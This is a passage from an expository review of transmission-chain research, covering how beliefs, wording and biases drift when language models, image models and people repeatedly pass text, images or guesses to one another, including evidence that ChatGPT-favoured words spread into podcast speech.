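Suppose a model always gives the most likely lifespan, and its prior has a clear peak at 80. It would answer roughly 80 whether asked about a man of 34 or a boy of 12. Nearly all of the 100 chains would end near 80, even if the model's prior gives a fair probability to deaths at 50 or 95. The chains would show the peak of the prior but not its spread. So for everyday quantities, a match between the most common answers is weaker evidence than a match between whole distributions.

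With coin flips, best guesses can create a pattern that isn't in the prior. In each round, the model saw ten flips and estimated how often the coin lands heads. A model that considers every possible bias equally likely and always gives its best guess would report the share of heads it saw. Ten flips of a fair coin often give six or seven heads. The next ten flips then come from a coin with that bias, and once all ten land the same way, all later flips will too. If such a chain starts with a fair coin, the chance that two flips of the current coin differ falls from 50 percent to 14 percent, on average, in 12 rounds. Sampling drift alone would therefore produce many coins that nearly always land on one side, much like the prior that Zhu and Griffiths report.

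Asking the same question with the same data many times would help show whether the chain can reveal a prior. It can if the answers vary as much as samples from a posterior should. If they hardly vary, the end of the chain has to be interpreted differently.

### When does a slight preference take over?

Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), consider a chain in which all learners share one prior and each picks the most likely hypothesis after seeing the previous learner's examples. They argue that after enough generations, all the probability ends up on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. A good alternative with a slightly lower prior would disappear, whereas in Griffiths and Kalish's chains of samplers, the less likely hypothesis keeps its share of the probability.

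The claim can't hold for every chain of this kind, because amplification depends on how much evidence each learner receives. In the museum example, learners who picked the more likely day all ended up choosing Monday when remarks were weak, but split evenly when remarks were reliable.

Ren and colleagues' experiments show this dependence. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral, all released by early 2024, on a puzzle about objects that may switch on a light. In each round, the model saw examples of which objects were present and whether the light was on. It stated a rule for each object, then used the rules to write examples for the next round. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added to the instructions a sentence about turning off the screen after the experiment. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to conclude that the screen does not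 switch on the light. They shifted faster when the hint was stronger, and shifted further when the examples gave weaker evidence.

The theory also covers chains with a filter, a step that rejects some hypotheses or examples before they reach the next learner. Such a chain should end at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass. In one version of the puzzle, the models started with eight correct examples. Without a filter, their final rules fit an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of these examples, depending on the model. When a separate program checked each rule against the original examples and reported the errors, the averages rose to between 6.5 and 7.7. Having a model check its own rule usually helped less.

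But the checking program did not remove the planted belief about the screen, which was at least as common with the program as without it. The original examples were consistent with that belief, so the program did not reject it. The researchers wanted this belief to spread, but a harmful one would have passed just as easily. Checking the sign on the museum's door would catch a wrong closing day such as "Monday", but checking only whether the claim sounds plausible would not.

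A filter can also work on examples when nobody can state the underlying rule. Ren and colleagues had models invent acronyms, using those from the previous round as a guide. Common words made up 10 to 50 percent of the acronyms at the start and, depending on the starting mixture, 44 to 98 percent in the final round. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the final share was 22 to 50 percent. They found a similar effect when they repeatedly retrained a model on its own answers. The answers grew longer, but they grew more slowly when the researchers told the judge ranking them to prefer concise ones.

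### Telephone games between models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models play a written version of telephone, or Chinese whispers. They used 20 texts written by people and six models, the newest being GPT-4o mini from 2024. In each chain, they told the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They ran five chains of 50 generations for every combination of text, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains.

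They measured four properties of the texts:

- **Toxicity**, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to nearly zero, whatever the model or task.
- **Positivity** stayed much the same when models rephrased the text and changed more in the other two tasks. With two of the models, the texts separated into a more positive and a less positive group.
- **Difficulty**, estimated from sentence length and hard words, could survive one step and still change greatly over many.
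- **Length** moved in different directions. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o mini.

Perez and colleagues describe these movements in terms of attractors, values toward which chains move from many starting points. To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial value. If texts of 500 characters end at 700 and texts of 1,500 characters end at 900, a difference of 1,000 characters has shrunk to 200, so the slope is 0.2. On this line, a text of 750 characters would end at 750, so the attractor is at 750. Its strength is 1 minus the slope, here 0.8. The slope corresponds to retention over a whole chain of 50 steps.

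They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This result is easy to get, because the method finds an attractor whenever differences between texts shrink at all. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Attraction was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". This order partly follows from the tasks themselves, since a continuation doesn't have to keep any of the text it continues.

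A single step was often a poor guide to later ones. In the "take inspiration" task, texts from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model were at first less toxic than those from the smaller Llama 3 model, but after nine generations the Llama texts were much less toxic. Testing one answer from each model could therefore lead someone to choose the more toxic model for a long chain.

### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

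Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two open models from 2023 in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a description, LLaVA described the picture, and Stable Diffusion XL drew a new one from that description. The researchers chose 100 starting prompts to be as different as possible and ran each at seven temperatures, for 700 runs of 100 steps each. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, went on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

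A clustering algorithm sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, which included stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, cities at night and palace interiors. Higher temperatures made the pictures change more from step to step, but the same themes appeared at every temperature. Chains that used other combinations of models also ended in clusters of similar pictures.

Hintze and colleagues overstate their result when they say in their summary that all runs converged to nearly identical pictures. Some of the 12 groups are broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The algorithm also found 15 to 20 groups when applied to each temperature separately, so the number 12 depends on the method. Still, the final picture usually had little to do with the starting prompt.

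A likely reason is that a short description leaves out most of a picture, and the image model fills the gaps with typical content. The choice of describing model explained about 14 percent of the variation in how much the content changed per step, compared with 0.2 percent for the choice of image model. Hintze and colleagues didn't test why, but the difference fits the idea that the important losses happen in the description.

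### What survives a hundred retellings?

The most recent model in these experiments is Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used it in *Lost Before Translation* to run chains of 100 steps, 100 times each. At every step, they told the model to share "the important parts of this information" with the next AI agent.

One text was a 195-word news article about a town that plans to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details, of which about nine survived on average, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. The town's name survived in every chain. Percentages and quotations usually disappeared within a few steps, and hedged statements, such as one that the budget was likely to increase, were among the first details to disappear.

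In another test, the researchers wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The tentative versions became firmer and the overconfident ones milder, with scores that began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 all ending near 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank by 87.5 percent, though the versions that began more certain still ended very slightly higher.

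After passing along a chain, a text that had presented three views on data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one in recognizable form. When four arguments about a policy appeared together, the chains kept 25 percent of the key ideas in the stronger arguments and 14 percent of those in the weaker ones. The difference was small or absent when each argument was passed on alone, so weak but valid arguments did worst when they appeared alongside stronger ones. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well.

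### Is it the chain or the instructions?

The instructions could have produced some of these effects. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, so a model that dropped minor details was following instructions. Kirby's learners tried to reproduce a whole language and failed because they had seen only part of it and couldn't remember it all. A language model has the whole text in its prompt and would probably have preserved much more of it if told to copy it word for word. The loss of facts therefore reflects repeated summarizing as much as transmission between models.

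The change in certainty is harder to explain this way. The model was not told to make tentative claims firmer or bold claims milder, yet both moved toward the same level. Perez and colleagues also found similar trends when they reworded the task, and stronger attraction in tasks that left the model more freedom. These results suggest that the instruction determines how much a model may change the text, while the model's own tendencies largely determine the direction of the change.

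Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of emotional posts give the clearest evidence that the wording of the instruction matters. After 100 steps, another model still classified 96 percent of the anxious posts as mainly anxious. The researchers then changed the instruction, telling the model to share the text with a human reader. After one step, only 27 percent of the posts counted as anxious, and 55 percent had become hopeful. The share of angry posts fell from 94 to 59 percent. For these emotions, changing the audience once altered the posts more than 100 repetitions did. If the researchers had used the second instruction throughout, they might have concluded that chains of models eliminate anxiety.

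### What readers made of the final texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text. Some read the original, and others read the version the chain produced after the final step for human readers.

| Text | What the researchers measured | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library article | Factual questions answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Tentative text on sweeteners | Credibility, from 1 to 7 | 3.78 | 4.42 |
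| Overconfident text on sweeteners | Credibility, from 1 to 7 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Three views on data privacy | Presents several perspectives fairly, from 1 to 7 | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Debate about a campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly, from 1 to 7 | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Highly emotional post | Feels genuine, from 1 to 7 | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains made texts seem more authoritative while readers learned less from them, but the two findings come from different texts, so the experiment doesn't show that readers trusted a text more while learning less from it. Readers learned less from the library article, and they noticed that something was missing, since they rated its information as less sufficient than readers of the original did. Credibility rose for the texts on sweeteners, which the researchers had written to sound too timid or too confident. A more moderate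 tone could make either kind more believable without misleading anyone.

Readers' opinions changed less than their knowledge. Support for the library project and for letting the controversial speaker come to campus differed little between the two groups. However, people who read the chain's version of the campus debate were less confident in their position than people who read the original (4.61 versus 5.31 on a seven-point scale). They also gave more weight to safety and about the same weight to free speech.

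## What happens when people and models alternate in one chain?

Each of those chains contained only people or only models. On the web, people and models take turns, and Griffiths and Kalish's theorem doesn't determine where such a chain settles if their priors differ. For two hypotheses, simple algebra gives the answer.

### A person, then a model

Let x be the probability that the latest learner believes the museum closes on Mondays. Each learner keeps a share λ of this probability, the retention, and replaces the rest with its own prior, p:

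new x = λ × x + (1 − λ) × p

People have a prior of 0.7 and a retention of 0.6, as in the earlier example. Suppose the model gives Monday a prior of 0.95 and has a retention of 0.2. The model's figures are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

Write h for the probability of Monday after a person's turn and m for the probability after the model's turn. Once the chain has settled, both stay the same from round to round:

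- Model's turn: m = 0.2 × h + 0.8 × 0.95
- Person's turn: h = 0.6 × m + 0.4 × 0.7

Putting the first line into the second gives h = 0.12 × h + 0.736, so h is 0.84 and m is 0.93. Without the model, people would have settled at 0.70. If the model has the same prior but a retention of 0.9, people settle at only 0.73.

| Model's retention | People settle at | Model settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores what it reads) | 0.85 | 0.95 |
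| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 1 (repeats what it reads) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model's prior is the same in every row, but its influence on people ranges from large to none. The learner that departs most from its data has the most influence on where the chain ends up. In general, people settle at a weighted average of the two priors. If λP is people's retention and λM is the model's, the model's prior gets a weight of λP × (1 − λM) / (1 − λP × λM). This weight is 55 percent when the model's retention is 0.2 and 13 percent when it is 0.9. People also lose influence as they trust their data more. If their retention rose to 0.9 while the model's stayed at 0.2, they would settle at 0.92.

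A strong prior usually lowers retention. If remarks are 90 percent reliable, raising a person's prior from 0.7 to 0.95 lowers her retention from 0.6 to 0.25. Retention also depends on the task. A model that was trained on one post about the museum and later answers from memory would probably retain little of the post. The same model might repeat the closing day accurately if its prompt included the museum's web page.

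### Learners who hardly change their minds

*When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) studied the same problem in chains of people with different priors. In the first simulation, each learner saw ten sentences of an invented language, judged how often they followed a grammatical rule, and produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half of the learners weakly expected the rule to hold in 67 percent of sentences on average, while the other half strongly expected it to hold in only 9 percent.

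By themselves, the flexible learners would have followed the rule 67 percent of the time and the inflexible ones 9 percent. The average of those rates is 38 percent, but the mixed chain settled at 27 percent. The flexible learners dropped to 36 percent, while the inflexible ones rose only to 17.5 percent.

The retention rule gives the same figures. The weak prior counts for as much as three sentences, so a flexible learner who sees ten has a retention of 10/13, or 0.77. The strong prior counts for as much as 11 sentences, so the other learners have a retention of 10/21, or 0.48. If the order of learners is random, each prior is weighted in proportion to the share of the data that its holder replaces, which is 0.23 for the weak prior and 0.52 for the strong one. The weighted average is 27 percent.

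A small minority of learners with a strong bias can heavily influence a chain. Navarro and colleagues simulated a population in which 95 percent of learners had no preference and 5 percent were almost certain that the rule held. The chain followed the rule nearly 80 percent of the time. When the learners picked the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling one, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth generation.

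Passing on more data increases the minority's influence on the chain. For the chain with the 5 percent minority, the retention rule gives 61 percent with ten sentences per learner and 78 percent with 100. The extra sentences raise the flexible majority's retention from 0.83 to 0.98, so these learners contribute almost nothing of their own, while the minority's retention rises only to 0.5.

The simulations also explain why Ferdinand and Zuidema found a plain average when they mixed samplers. Their learners held their different priors with equal strength, so none gave way more than the others. In other simulations by Navarro and colleagues, the average belief shifted only when the most confident learners were mostly on one side. Confident learners on opposite sides cancelled each other out, although the chain still made people's answers more alike.

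Navarro and colleagues then collected answers from real people. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked students in Sydney and online workers in the United States who would be prime minister afterwards. The choices were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the main parties, and John Howard and Gordon Brown, retired prime ministers of Australia and Britain. In the main task, 320 participants first read a recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. About 60 percent of the Americans took the friend's advice, whichever name it was, while the Australians mostly chose Turnbull regardless.

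The researchers used these answers to build simulated chains in which each person's choice became the next person's advice. In chains of only Americans, Brown was the most common answer, at 42 percent. Once Australians made up 10 to 20 percent of the chain, Turnbull became the most common answer. In chains that were 90 percent Australian, even the Americans chose Turnbull 47 percent of the time.

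Here the inflexible learners knew more, and the chain improved because they ignored bad advice. Inflexible learners who were wrong would have influenced the chain just as much. A language model with a firm expectation about museums has the same kind of influence as the Australians, but whether it also knows more than the other learners depends on the museum.

### An algorithm that chooses what people respond to

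In the museum chain, a learner can hear any remark that the previous one might make. A recommender system, however, shows mainly the items it predicts a user will like, then learns from the user's reactions. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, adapted Griffiths and Kalish's chain to this case. The algorithm's current hypothesis determines which items appear next, and the chain settles at a mixture of the prior and the bias that this selection introduces.

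The selection lets the algorithm correct only one kind of mistake. If it wrongly predicts that a user will like a film, it shows her the film, she rejects it, and the algorithm corrects itself. If it wrongly predicts that she will dislike a film, it doesn't show it and gets no correction. An app that recommends museums for a Monday outing would have the same problem. Users would soon report a listed museum that was closed, but no one would report that an unlisted museum was open.

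Sun and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of recommendation and feedback with three algorithms. One favoured items it predicted the user would like, one chose items at random, and one chose the items whose predictions were least certain. The second and third approached the true boundary between liked and disliked items, but the algorithm that favoured predicted likes came to predict fewer and fewer liked items. Sun and colleagues call the liked items that it wrongly rated as probably disliked a blind spot. This blind spot contained 4 percent of all liked items with artificial data and 75 percent with real film ratings. The algorithm's reliance on genre alone, which is a poor predictor of whether somebody likes a film, may partly explain the difference.

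The blind spot grew significantly when the simulated user responded to every recommendation, but hardly changed when the user responded to one in a hundred. Each response gave the algorithm more data about the items it already favoured.

The simulated user had fixed tastes and always answered honestly, so the errors came entirely from what she had the chance to answer. But the simulations leave out the other half of the loop, in which the algorithm's output changes people.

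### A small bias that grew on its way through a neural network

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from real people to a neural network and back to real people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

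The researchers trained the network on these 5,000 answers and gave it 300 new sets. It answered "more sad" for 65 percent of them. A network trained on the correct answers got 96 percent right and showed almost no bias, so the task was not too hard.

Next, 50 new people judged faces by themselves and were unbiased on average, answering "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Then, in six blocks of trials, they saw the network's answer after giving their own and could change their mind, which they did a third of the time when the two answers differed. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's judgement of the same face also shifted. In the first block, 51 percent of these answers were "more sad". By the last block it was 61 percent, about three-quarters of the way from the participants' baseline to the network's rate.

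To test whether the network's answers or people's beliefs about AI explained this, Glickman and Sharot ran three more versions, each with 50 new people. In two of them, a group of people replaced the network. This group studied 100 answers from the first participants, then judged new faces. It answered "more sad" 55 percent of the time, not significantly more often than in the answers it had studied. The researchers also switched the labels, so that some participants believed the network was a person and others believed people's answers came from an AI.

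| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" in those answers | "More sad" in participants' own answers, first to last block | Changed their answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 65% | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| Network | A person | 65% | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 55% | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| People | People | 55% | No significant rise (51% on average) | 11% |

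Both the answers and the label made a difference. Participants who thought human answers came from an AI ended up with the same bias as the people who gave them, while those who knew the answers came from people did not. In terms of the chain, the label "AI" raised people's retention. The network also had a larger bias to pass on, and its answers were more consistent than a person's, which made the pattern easier to learn.

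### Why did the network exaggerate?

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exploited the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. People had judged only 63 percent of the sets correctly. To test this, they trained the network on two artificial datasets. In the first, all the answers were correct except for 3 percent, which they switched to create a small bias toward "more sad". The network trained on these answers showed a bias of exactly 3 percentage points. In the second, the answers were random except for the same small bias, and the network trained on them answered "more sad" every time.

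That is what one would expect from a learner that maximizes, always choosing the most likely answer. If the answers are unrelated to the faces and 53 percent of them are "more sad", then always saying "more sad" is right 53 percent of the time, and no other strategy does better. When the faces do predict the answers, the network can use them, and a small imbalance matters less. People's real answers lay between these extremes, and so did the bias that the network learned from them.

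### An accurate algorithm also teaches people

The same influence can improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs: one that was always correct, one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, and one with random errors. Participants decided how much weight to give the program before seeing its answer, so they couldn't copy it.

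With the accurate program, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased program, their estimates shifted upward by about 2 points. In follow-up experiments, where people worked with only one program for longer, the improvement and the bias both grew over time. Relative to where people started, the two programs had about equal influence, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more, so they were less likely to notice the influence that made their estimates worse.

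A third experiment used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the pictures showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

None of these systems was a language model. The network in the first experiment was a small image classifier that learned only from people's answers, while a language model has read a vast amount of other text, some of which may contradict a particular group's bias. The experiment also covered only one pass from people to a network and back, because nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people who had reached 61 percent. It doesn't show whether a second pass would have added more bias, or how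 long people kept the bias after the experiment.

### Who keeps the story and who changes it?

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) reports a large storytelling experiment with one network of people, one of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one of both. Each network was a grid of 25 positions. All the networks began with the same story, about a man named John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, participants picked a story from a neighbouring position, elaborated on it and passed it on.

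The researchers measured diversity by how few words the stories shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. It started highest in the network of models but fell by 0.03 over the rounds. In the mixed network it started low, rose by 0.10 and ended higher than in the other two networks. Separate readers, who didn't know who had written each story, rated the models' stories as the most creative, at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people's stories and 2.3 for the mixed network's.

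Shiiku and colleagues attribute the change in diversity to what people and models each kept from the original story. People kept John, the cat and the keys until the end. GPT-4o dropped most of the original story and repeatedly turned to dreams and outer space, so the models' stories grew alike by sharing these new themes. In the mixed network, the models added new material while people kept some of the old.

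The result is less secure than one might expect with 879 human participants. Each condition had 625 contributions, exactly enough for one network, so there is no way to tell how much another network of the same kind would have differed. The shared starting story also lowers people's scores on this measure, because writers who keep John and his cat produce similar stories. Part of the rise in the mixed network must reflect its gradual move away from the starting story.

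A later experiment found almost the reverse. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of a story into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each step went to a different person or to an AI agent. The agents tended to preserve and elaborate what they received, while people more often removed or transformed it. Stories written only by AI were again rated more creative, but this time they were less diverse than stories written only by people.

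The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' chains began with a writing prompt rather than a finished story, so people had no shared plot to preserve. An agent revising a draft after a review has a reason to keep most of it, whereas Shiiku and colleagues asked for creative elaboration. How much people and models retain therefore depends on the task, and a figure measured in one task may not apply to another.

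### Where a person enters the chain

Li and colleagues mainly asked where one kind of human contribution helps most in a chain that otherwise consists of AI agents. They compared stories in which people did only one step (planning, drafting, reviewing or revising), and collected 427 stories in all, including those from the all-human and all-AI chains.

Stories became much more diverse when people did the planning or revision than when they did the drafting or reviewing. But human revision also lowered creativity ratings, while stories that people had planned were rated as highly as those written by AI alone. The variety from the human plans remained through all the later steps, even though AI agents did those steps.

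Under the retention rule, the last learner has an advantage because no one after it dilutes its contribution, which fits the effect of human revision. The effect of planning depends on the agents' high retention. An agent that received an unusual plan wrote an unusual story, and the agents after it kept the main idea. If they had discarded as much as GPT-4o did in the story networks, the plan would probably have made little difference by the end.

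A reviewer's influence is less direct, because someone else has to act on the comments. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of such research, describes a similar pattern in chains that wrote computer code. AI judges gave inflated scores and preferred AI output, but replacing a human judge with an AI one did no harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions.

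### Searching for a hidden word

Unlike the storytelling experiments, the experiment in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) had a correct answer. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess learned how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. Each player had ten guesses, and the best one went to the next player as a hint. Each chain had ten players, who were all people, all Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a random mixture of the two.

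Mixed chains scored highest overall, although chains of people had caught up by the last two turns. The average best guess per player was 88 points in mixed chains, compared with 65 for Gemini alone. Gemini alone kept guessing words close to the hint in 99 percent of its turns, even when the hint was poor. Only 37 percent of the words in its chains were distinct, compared with 58 percent in mixed chains and a higher share in chains of people.

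In the mixed chains, Gemini did much better than it had alone, while people scored about the same as in human-only chains. Gemini searched close to the hint it was given, so it benefited from good hints. People supplied better hints because they searched more widely when the one they received was poor. Combining Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also raised the average, but only to 73. Some of the benefit therefore came from mixing different kinds of player, but people contributed something that GPT-5.1 did not.

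This experiment has a safeguard that the museum chain lacks. Every guess received a correct score, and only the best one passed to the next player, so a bad guess couldn't displace a better one from the same turn. Useful discoveries by machines can also last in such conditions. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues in which three artificial agents in the first generation had learned a counterintuitive solution to a problem. Only one in 600 people found the solution alone, but it spread and persisted through four later all-human generations.

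### A language shaped by both

When a person and a model have to understand each other, either could adapt. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) taught pairs of participants made-up words for coloured shapes. The partners then took turns naming a picture for the other to pick out. Fifteen pairs were two people, 15 were two agents based on Meta's Llama 3 model, and 15 were one person and one agent.

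The languages started out random and changed in all three conditions. Pairs of agents ended up using the same word for several pictures more often than pairs of people did. On average, 62 percent of the agents' words were unique, compared with 84 percent for people, and the agents' words were longer. Mixed pairs were closer to human pairs in the number of different words they used and in the length and variety of those words, but they understood each other less well. In the last round, mixed pairs picked the right picture about 66 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for pairs of people.

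Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. The retention rule suggests that people changed the language more because they remembered less of it, and so it came to suit them. When participants first had to produce the words they had studied, people got only 10 percent exactly right, while the agents, which had the vocabulary in their prompts, got 45 percent. A model that had to rely on its own memory, or that had firm expectations about the words, might have shifted the language toward its own biases.

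### When does mixing add variety, and when does it add bias?

In the museum example, mixed chains have less variety than chains of people but more than chains of models, so the effect of mixing depends partly on which of the two is the comparison. Two learners from separate chains of people disagree about the closing day 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for two people in mixed chains where the model's retention is 0.2, and less than 10 percent for learners in chains made up only of models with a prior of 0.95. The word game results had the same order.

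When people and models have different preferences, mixing them can also produce more variety than either would alone, as in the last rounds of the story networks. Suppose people give Monday a prior of 0.9, the model gives it 0.1, and both have a retention of 0.6. In separate chains, two learners of the same kind would disagree 18 percent of the time. If people and the model alternate, people settle at 0.6 and the model at 0.4, and disagreement within each group rises to 48 percent. Similarly, people's preference for John and GPT-4o's preference for outer space kept each other from dominating.

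In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the network learned a tendency from people and exaggerated it. When new people adopted its answers, nothing in the chain favoured "more happy". A language model that learned from people that museums usually close on Mondays, and then always said Monday, would likewise strengthen their expectation. A model trained on different sources from the ones people read could oppose it instead.

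The number of people who use the same model also matters. In each story network or word game, different people supplied the material that a model worked on. When people instead start from a model's suggestion, they may all receive a similar one. Youngblood and colleagues report a study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. People who worked without ChatGPT all had different ideas, while 94 percent of the ideas developed with it shared concepts with others, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

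More variety improves a collection of stories, but it doesn't always make factual answers more accurate. Suppose a museum closes one day a week, and a chain's answers about which day shift from 95 percent Monday to an even split between Monday and Tuesday. The answers have become more accurate only if the museum closes on Tuesdays, which someone in the chain would have to check.

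## Is the loop already at work outside the laboratory?

On the open web, researchers can't control who talks to which model or what each learner sees, as they can in an experiment, so they have mostly studied the loop one step at a time. The clearest evidence that models change people comes from podcasts and concerns a few conspicuous words.

### Did people start to talk like ChatGPT?

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more than people do. When GPT-3.5 polished scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. "Delve" became more common in scientific papers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but authors may simply have pasted in the model's text.

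Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. For the 2026 revision, they gathered English-language podcasts and used an audio classifier to discard scripted ones, which left 824,634 episodes with 737,083 hours of conversation.

To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison out of cases the event should not have affected, here other words. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they picked 100 words whose frequency in podcasts had followed a similar course over the previous six years and that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They left out close synonyms, because if "delve" displaces "examine", "examine" no longer shows what would have happened anyway. They then weighted the 100 words so that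 their average matched the earlier course of "delve" as closely as possible, and followed that average past November 2022.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent above this comparison, with a 95 percent interval of 22 to 63 percent. When Yakura and colleagues ran the same procedure on each of the 100 comparison words, none differed as much from its own control. The rise was about 30 percent in business and education podcasts, though the education estimate is less certain, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly became less common.

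Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. By early 2026 it was 15 percent below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a sample of podcasts of all kinds. Use of "meticulous", "boast" and "showcase" remained elevated.

By then, people had begun to treat "delve" as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI's newer models had nearly stopped overusing it. If speakers had only stopped seeing the word in ChatGPT's answers, their use of it should have returned to normal. A fall below normal suggests that some of them avoided it. Learners in Griffiths and Kalish's chains never do this, because they respond only to what they hear, not to its source. Knowing the source can apparently reverse the influence, at least for a word people have learned to recognize.

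### Were these words becoming popular anyway?

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) had already raised this objection in a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They collected 22.1 million words of mostly unscripted speech from 17 podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with language models, 14 became more common and six less common. As a group, the 20 words became significantly more common, while their synonyms did not. Use of "delve" rose by 47 percent, but the increase was from about 30 uses to about 50, which could be chance.

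Anderson and colleagues note that many of these words were already spreading before 2022. Models may have learned and amplified this trend, or it may have continued without them. The study could not estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, so it does not establish the cause.

The synthetic controls answer much of this objection, because they compare each word that was already rising with other words that were rising too. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates as false release dates for ChatGPT. On average, the use of ChatGPT's favourite words didn't accelerate after any of these dates, and acceleration appeared only when the period under study reached the real release. Coincidence might explain one word taking off at that moment, but it is a less likely explanation for a whole group of words that have little in common except one model's preference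 for them. The comparison would still be somewhat inaccurate if ChatGPT also changed how often people use the control words, which Yakura and colleagues can't rule out.

The podcasts also don't show how the words reached the speakers. A guest may have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with it, or from a colleague. Anderson and colleagues argue that proving the cause would require following individual speakers over time and recording what they read and which tools they use.

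Direct contact with a chatbot can change people's word choice, at least briefly. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people each play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", assigned at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. However, the test took place in the same session, and participants were describing the pictures for a future player of the same game, so some may have kept a word because it had just worked.

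### How much of the web do models write?

Models affect later training data through the text they write and through what people write after learning from them. Detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of machine writing, can measure only the text that models write directly. They also miss some of that text and mistakenly flag some human writing.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an archive that OpenAI lists among its training sources. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new websites from the Internet Archive. Graphite, a marketing firm, counted only articles and lists.

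| Source | Pages | Written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, since early 2025 | About 50% (mainly AI-written) |

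The figures vary partly because crawls mix pages written before ChatGPT existed with newer ones. The figures for recent pages are therefore higher, although only 10 to 15 percent of pages in the Pew sample carry a date, and those pages may not be typical.

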